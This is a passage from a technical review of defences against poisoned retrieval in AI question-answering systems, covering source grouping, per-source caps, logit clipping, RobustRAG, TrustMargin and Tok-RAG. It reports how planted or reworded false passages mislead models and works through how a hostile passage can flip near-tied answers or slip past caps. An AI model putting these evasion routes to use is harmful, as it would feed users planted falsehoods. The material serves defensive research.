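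Lee and Kim also placed each group of six in a prompt with four genuine passages, two of which supported the right answer. Qwen2.5 72B gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time with near-identical passages and 22.8% with reworded ones. Yet it answered correctly only 16.4% of the time with near-identical passages, compared with 19.2% with reworded ones, because it more often abstained or gave some other wrong answer. Lee and Kim didn't measure accuracy after filtering.

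Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles, grouped the reports that appeared to share an origin, and showed the judging model one report per group. Their text comparison linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original but none of 200 articles that a language model had reworded. They therefore added a second test, which measures the share of a report's named people, places and organisations that are missing from an earlier, similar report. A low share suggests a rewrite.

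Without grouping, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. With grouping, it accepted 9% of those spread by copies, 14% of those spread by rewrites and 34% of those spread by rewrites with invented details. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount. Acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2. The second test recognised only 17% of real articles that journalists had derived from a common source, so it works better on machine rewrites than on ordinary news.

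The assumption that similar texts are copies is also unreliable. Two people who check independently may both write that Everest is the highest mountain, in almost the same words. Bara proves that no method that sees only the reports can tell copying from independent confirmation in general, because both can produce the same set of texts, which would deserve a different level of confidence in each case. In an experiment, changing how similar the reports looked shifted the number of groups a duplicate filter found by 1.43 on average, while a fourfold change in the number of original documents shifted it by 0.04.

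### Capping each source instead of each passage

Grouping passages by origin gives each source one vote, however many of its passages the retriever returns. Suppose five of eight passages come from one hostile source and the other three from three honest ones. Each honest passage gives 0.9 of its vote to Everest and 0.05 to Fuji, and each hostile passage gives its whole vote to Fuji. If each passage has a vote, Everest receives 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 and Fuji receives 3 × 0.05 + 5 = 5.15. If each source has one vote, Fuji's total falls to 1.15 and Everest wins.

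The norm budget works similarly. The system averages the clipped adjustments within each source, then averages the sources. With four sources and a fixed divisor of four, one source can shift a logit by at most C/4, whether it supplies one passage or five. Over 200 tokens, ρ is 6.25 for removing that source, compared with 39 for removing five separately capped passages.

When there are fewer groups, each source gets a larger share, so an honest site with one mistaken page also has more influence. Karunanidhi's proposed quota limits untrusted entries as a class, while a source cap would also apply to trusted publishers.

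One vote per source can also discard useful evidence. If a medical institute publishes five separate trials, counting them as one report ignores four of them. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling four language models to count only each source's earliest report. When a source's reports erred independently, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6.1-sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and it moved their estimates further from the exact probability. Counting a source once is correct only when its reports are pure copies. A discount that Bara credits to Wu (2026) instead gives each of m related reports a weight of 1/(1 + r(m − 1)). Bara shows that this weight is exact when the errors are normally distributed and every pair has correlation r. The discount requires an estimate of r, and an attacker would benefit from making r look small.

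The hardest part is deciding what counts as one source. Counting sources by web address is easy but misses the agency stories and shared ownership that Metales and colleagues found. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) uses a stricter standard, under which two sources are independent only if their support comes from separate reporting, experiments or data. Two sites that republish the same press release therefore count as one source. Applying this standard requires records of where the information came from, which many web pages lack.

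The filter in He's thesis demoted passages that didn't come from an approved list of official documents. This raised accuracy on the attacked questions from 42.1% to 85.7%, but some poisoned content still reached the model through the system's network of extracted facts, whose descriptions didn't record their source documents. A source cap on passages alone would have the same gap.

No study discussed so far tests a source cap on next-token probabilities or logits against an attacker. Metales and colleagues ran the closest test, grouping detected copies and passing one report from each group to a judge. Their method doesn't address outlets that coordinate on a false claim without copying each other, which they describe as an open problem. If an attacker controls four such outlets, a source cap counts them as four separate sources.

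## Attacks that fit inside the cap, and the cost to correct documents

Even if every source has one capped vote, an attacker may need less influence than the cap allows. When the two most likely tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a small shift reverses their order. If the token is a "not", a digit or the first word of an answer, that change can reverse the meaning.

### A margin of 0.2 against a cap of 0.25

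Suppose a user asks whether a beginner can safely climb Mount Fuji in winter. The system uses up to eight passages and clips each one's adjustments at C = 1. With seven benign passages, "No" leads "Yes" by 0.2 logits. A hostile eighth passage can lower "No" by 0.125 and raise "Yes" by 0.125. This changes the gap by 0.25, the most the cap allows, so "Yes" now leads by 0.05.

If no other word has a noticeable chance, the probability of "No" falls only from 55.0% to 48.8%. Under sampling, this changes about six answers in a hundred. Under greedy decoding, it changes every answer to this question, because the system always picks the most likely token. If the hostile passage displaces an honest one, it could overturn any lead below 0.5.

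The passage doesn't need to influence anything after the "Yes". All the runs, including the one without retrieval, then continue a text that begins with "Yes", and a model tends to follow that opening with reasons for it. The honest passages may still shift later sentences towards a warning.

Most near-ties are harmless because the leading tokens are often synonyms. An operator can also detect the dangerous ones, because the norm budget allows a check on the observed gap, and a lead of 0.05 fails it. The system could then decline to answer, though a refusal may suit an attacker just as well.

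### Tests with plausible falsehoods

Even a subtly false passage can mislead a model. *RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) tested five models on 700 multiple-choice questions about academic subjects. A language model turned the test questions into reference documents, then wrote corrupted versions, with instructions to make the corruption subtle, moderate or obvious. The table gives accuracy in percent when the system retrieved only correct documents and when it retrieved only documents that contradicted the right answer.

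| Model | No retrieval | Correct | Subtle contradiction | Moderate | Obvious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 67.1 | 59.7 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 44.9 | 35.7 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 38.0 | 23.1 | 33.9 |

Accuracy was lowest with moderate contradictions for all five models, although the three levels differed by less than two points for Claude Opus 4.6. No human readers checked the three levels, so the dip may partly reflect what the generator produced for "moderate". For documents that stated a wrong answer as fact, the level changed accuracy by at most about four points.

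These tests used a shared prompt without any cap. They are evidence that plausible wording works, but they don't show that its effect would fit within a given C. A passage that reads as moderate can still shift the logits a long way, and clipping would reduce that shift.

*Logic Hijacking of RAG* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a single fluent false document against several defences. The system retrieved five passages per question, and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers, out of 100 questions in each set, that a language model judged to endorse the false claim.

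| Defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 82 | 40 |
| Model explains which evidence supports its answer | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Rewording the retrieved passages | 63 | 77 | 39 |
| Weighing passages against the model's own knowledge | 30 | 46 | 21 |
| Reading each passage separately, as in RobustRAG | 43 | 39 | 20 |

Reading passages separately roughly halved the attack's success rate, but one malicious passage among five still often determined the answer. A single vote can decide the answer when the honest passages give little support, and even without an attack the system answered only 66 of the 100 questions from Natural Questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how much the isolation defence reduced accuracy when there was no attack.

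### The same limit blocks corrections

A cap limits the size of an adjustment whether or not the passage is true. Clipping keeps every gap within 2C of its no-retrieval value, so if the model prefers a wrong answer by more than 2C without retrieval, no number of correct passages can change the greedy choice.

This matters most for news. Suppose a city elected a new mayor after the model's training ended, and without retrieval the old mayor's name leads by 5 logits. With C = 1, passages about the election can reduce that lead to 3 at best, whether there are eight or eight hundred. The new mayor's probability rises from 0.7% to 4.7%. The new mayor's name can take the lead only if C is above 2.5. But eight hostile passages could then overturn a correct answer that led by 5, and one hostile passage in an empty place could change a gap by 0.625 instead of 0.25.

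Votes that don't use the no-retrieval distribution avoid this problem. In RobustRAG's summed-probability version with η = 0, the new mayor's name wins if eight passages give it and the model follows each one when it reads it alone, but a false answer also wins if most of the passages are malicious.

Voting handles corrections less well. A true correction may at first appear in only one document while seven older ones repeat the error, so it loses the vote, as a planted falsehood would. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring several sources before a system overturns an established fact, but that rule would also hold back a true correction until other sources had confirmed or copied it.

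The cap also makes answers from private records less reliable, even though the model often has no wrong belief about them to correct. Suppose a company's documents give an employee's four-digit phone extension, and the model without retrieval gives each digit a probability of 10%. If all eight passages contain the extension and shift the output as far as the cap allows at C = 1, the probability of the right digit rises to 45%. Greedy decoding then gets the extension right, but sampling gets all four digits right only about 4% of the time. If just one passage contains the extension, the probability of the right digit rises only to 12.5%, and a slight existing preference for another digit is enough to make that digit more likely. The model may also favor replying that it doesn't know, and if that preference exceeds 2C, the passages can't reverse it.

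The cap affects unfamiliar names most. With C = 1, a token that starts at a probability of 1 in a million can reach only about 7 in a million, even if every passage supports it. Raising it to 50% would take a C of 6.9. Even if clipping affects only about 5% of tokens, as in the medical text from Vinod and colleagues, that is 5,000 tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000. A name that the model learns only from the passage is likely to be among them.

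A cap could forfeit large gains from correct documents. In tests by Yang and colleagues, correct documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 42.3% to 98.6%. That is close to a best case, because the documents came from the test questions themselves.

### Why no fixed setting suits every collection

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, formalise this trade-off. They score a right answer +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. Let π be the probability that an answer given by the retrieved text is right. Any rule fixed in advance has an average score of

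π S₁ + (1 − π) S₀

where S₁ is its score when the text is right and S₀ its score when the text is wrong. This is a straight line in π, provided that collections differ only in how often their texts are right. Always repeating the text scores 2π − 1. Always ignoring it scores the same at every π. A loose cap behaves more like the first rule and a tight one more like the second. A system that knew π could pick whichever rule was best for that value, and would therefore do at least as well as any fixed rule.

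Pham Van and Tran asked the same questions with different versions of the supporting facts, some correct and some altered to give a wrong answer. None of the existing methods they tested did well on both. AdaCAD, the version of context-aware decoding that amplifies the text's influence more when the text changes the output more, scored highest on correct facts with Llama 3.1 8B. But in 267 cases where the facts were wrong and the model could answer correctly without them, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time, compared with 19.9% for an ordinary prompt.

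### Answers that need several passages

Isolation can also lose the correct answer when no single passage contains it. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a question asking what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. A paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and another about Temple gives the position. A run that reads only the first paragraph doesn't learn the position, and a run that reads only the second can't tell that Temple is the right person. Unless the model already knows the missing link, both runs answer "I don't know", and RobustRAG discards both responses.

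Kumar used a model to estimate whether a text supports a statement. For statements containing the right answer, the model assigned an average probability of 0.103 when given one of the two necessary paragraphs and 0.560 when given both. When Kumar used such scores to remove paragraphs before generation, the results were worse than with no filtering for every combination of three question sets, three model sizes and two prompts. The loss was larger when a more capable model wrote the answer. This test filtered passages rather than counting their votes, but a vote based on one paragraph also lacks the information in the other.

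The attention mask from Dekel and colleagues loses less, but it sets no cap. All the passages stay in one prompt, so the answer can draw on several of them, although the model can't interpret the paragraph about Temple in light of the one about the film.

Another option is to split the question and vote on each part, as the RobustRAG paper suggests. The system would first establish who played Corliss Archer, then ask what position Temple held. Kumar found that checking paragraphs against the right sub-question raised the AUROC for later steps from 0.546, almost chance, to 0.840. With sub-questions written by Qwen2.5 7B, it rose only to 0.637.

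Some questions need several retrieval steps even without a defence. One example in *DeFT-RAG* (2026) is where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of the album *Darlings* formed his band. Answering it requires tracing the album to Kevin Drew, the band to Toronto and the buses to the Toronto Coach Terminal. In one test set, a single search on the original question found the whole chain for only 7% of three-step questions.

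Each extra step in a chain of lookups is another place to attack. If the first vote names the wrong actress, the system looks up the wrong person, and accurate passages about her then support a wrong answer. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) describes a similar weakness in models that read all the documents in one prompt, where the chain breaks if the model fails to use one necessary document, however prominent the others are. When each step has its own vote, the chain withstands only as many malicious passages per step as its weakest vote does.

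### Caps that loosen when the model is unsure

One way to address these drawbacks is to loosen the cap where the model has little knowledge to protect. Some decoding methods, such as AdaCAD, already vary the weight on the retrieved text from token to token. *CoCoA* (2025) also uses the model's confidence to set this weight.

The clipping limit C could also vary, for example by being 1 when the no-retrieval model's top token leads by at least 1 logit and 4 when the lead is smaller. C would then depend only on φ₀, which no passage affects at a given step, so the usual per-token guarantee holds with whichever C applies. But where C is 4, one passage in an empty place can change a logit gap by 1 instead of 0.25, and these are the tokens where the no-retrieval model's top choice has the smallest lead. A hostile passage could also steer the answer towards such tokens, because φ₀ depends on the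 answer so far.

The total privacy loss for a whole answer is then hard to state in advance. Vinod and colleagues distinguish guarantees that an operator can calculate before running the system from those that depend on the output. To keep a guarantee of the first kind while C varies, the operator would have to assume C = 4 at every token, which makes the privacy loss ρ sixteen times as large as at C = 1.

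The guarantee for each passage fails if the passages themselves can change C. Suppose C rises from 1 to 4 when at least five of eight passages agree. Four passages that copied the same error each raise Fuji's logit by 4 and lower Everest's by 4, while the other passages change nothing. With C = 1, Everest's lead falls from 2 to 1. If a hostile fifth passage makes the same claim in an empty slot, C becomes 4 and Fuji leads by 3. That one passage has moved the gap by 4 logits, four times the limit under a fixed C of 4. Only the limit on all the passages together still holds, at twice the largest C, or 8 logits.

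An attacker can influence agreement among passages, the retriever's relevance scores (which raise the weight in Grounded Decoding), and the divergence between outputs with and without the text. Divergence is also a poor guide to whether the text is correct, even when nobody is attacking. In tests by Pham Van and Tran, when the supplied facts were wrong, AdaCAD's average weight was 0.375 if the model could answer correctly unaided and 0.367 if it couldn't. The weight responded to the conflict but didn't distinguish which side was right.

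### TrustMargin

Instead of adjusting a cap, a system can generate one answer with retrieval and one without, then choose between them. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, make this choice with the model's own probabilities:

1. Generate a direct answer from the question alone and a retrieved answer from the question and passages.
2. Compute each answer's average log-probability per token given the question alone, the question with the passages, and the passages alone.
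3. Subtract the direct answer's score from the retrieved answer's, using the question alone. This is the prior margin.
4. For each answer, subtract its score given the passages alone from its score given the question with the passages. The retrieved answer's result minus the direct answer's is the binding margin.
5. Return the retrieved answer if the prior margin plus half the binding margin exceeds −1.5. Otherwise return the direct answer.

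Step 4 discounts names that the passages merely make prominent. A name that is likely after the passages whether or not the model sees the question gains little from this step.

The tests used two sets of complex questions and 20 retrieved passages per question. The table shows average F1 scores for word overlap.

| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval | TrustMargin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.8 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
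| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.6 | 27.7 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.3 | 36.3 | 42.6 |

Choosing the better answer every time would have scored 11 to 13 points higher than always using the better single source, and TrustMargin achieved 25% to 41% of that gain. It kept the direct answer in only 60% to 66% of the cases where that answer was better. It relied less on retrieval when many of the passages were random, but the noise test included no hostile passages.

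The rule gives no guarantee against these attacks, because the binding margin has no upper limit. In the mountain example, if we treat each name as one token, the prior margin for Fuji is −2, so Fuji wins when its binding margin exceeds 1. The binding margin comes entirely from runs that read the passages, so a hostile passage could in principle make it large enough to offset any prior margin.

Clipping it would restore a guarantee. With a limit of 2, for example, a retrieved answer could never replace a direct answer that scored more than 2.5 higher without the passages. The same limit would also stop a correct document about a new mayor from changing the answer if the model favored the old mayor by that much.

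### Tok-RAG

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, make the choice separately for each token. Their Tok-RAG method runs the model with and without passages in parallel. When the two runs pick different tokens, it estimates whether retrieval does more good than harm for that token.

In the theory, the output distribution with retrieval is a blend of the model's distribution without retrieval and a distribution that represents the retrieved text. D is the distance from the output distribution to the retrieved text's distribution, and M is the distance from the output distribution to the model's distribution without retrieval, both measured as sums of absolute differences in probability. According to the theory, the benefit exceeds the harm when D is smaller than M.

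The retrieved text's distribution can't be observed directly, so Tok-RAG estimates it from attention and word similarity in one of the model's later layers. It then converts this estimate, along with the model's output distributions with and without the passages, into average word embeddings. If the embedding for the output with passages is at least as close to the retrieved text's embedding as to the one for the output without passages, Tok-RAG uses the token from the run with passages.

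In tests with Llama 2 7B, Tok-RAG helped most when every passage was irrelevant, raising accuracy on TriviaQA from 43.8% to 53.5%. With none of these distractors among the passages, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 85.7%. Its estimate of which run had the right next token was less reliable, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.82 across three models and four datasets.

The distractors were irrelevant texts that ranked highly in search, not false statements about the answer. A persuasive falsehood could defeat the rule, because the rule counts a larger shift towards the retrieved text and away from the model's own distribution as a larger benefit. In the theory, a large difference between the retrieved text and the model's knowledge is a sign of useful new information, which assumes that the text is close to the truth. Tok-RAG also sets no cap, since it can accept the token generated with the passages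 however far they have shifted the output distribution.

### A setting that the operator controls

Pham Van and Tran leave part of the decision to the operator, who states π, the share of retrieved texts expected to be right. Their system collects candidate answers from the text and from the model, and a trained classifier estimates each one's probability P of being right. The training data had π₀ = 0.25. For answers taken from the text, the system changes the log-odds to

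logit P + logit π − logit π₀

where logit P is ln(P/(1 − P)). It returns the most probable answer if that probability exceeds ½ and otherwise abstains. A text-based answer with P = 0.4 rises to 0.67 if the operator states π = 0.5, and falls to 0.18 at π = 0.1.

When π was set to the true share of correct texts, the system was not significantly worse than the best competing method at any mixture of correct and wrong facts. It led by up to 26 points, measured as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It had no lead when nearly all the texts were correct.

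The system did worse on new data. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, it scored −29.1 with Llama, while a method that ignored the documents and abstained on most questions scored −9.5. The classifier gave answers an average probability of 0.49 of being right, but only 18% were. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, most of which Qwen3.5 35B got wrong unaided, the system scored 2.0 with that model and an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

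A hostile passage can raise its own answer's score because the classifier's probabilities depend partly on the text, even though no passage can change the π that an operator has entered. An overall π may also be a poor estimate for a targeted question. If an attacker plants documents for one question in ten thousand, the share of correct texts can fall to zero for that question while the average hardly changes.
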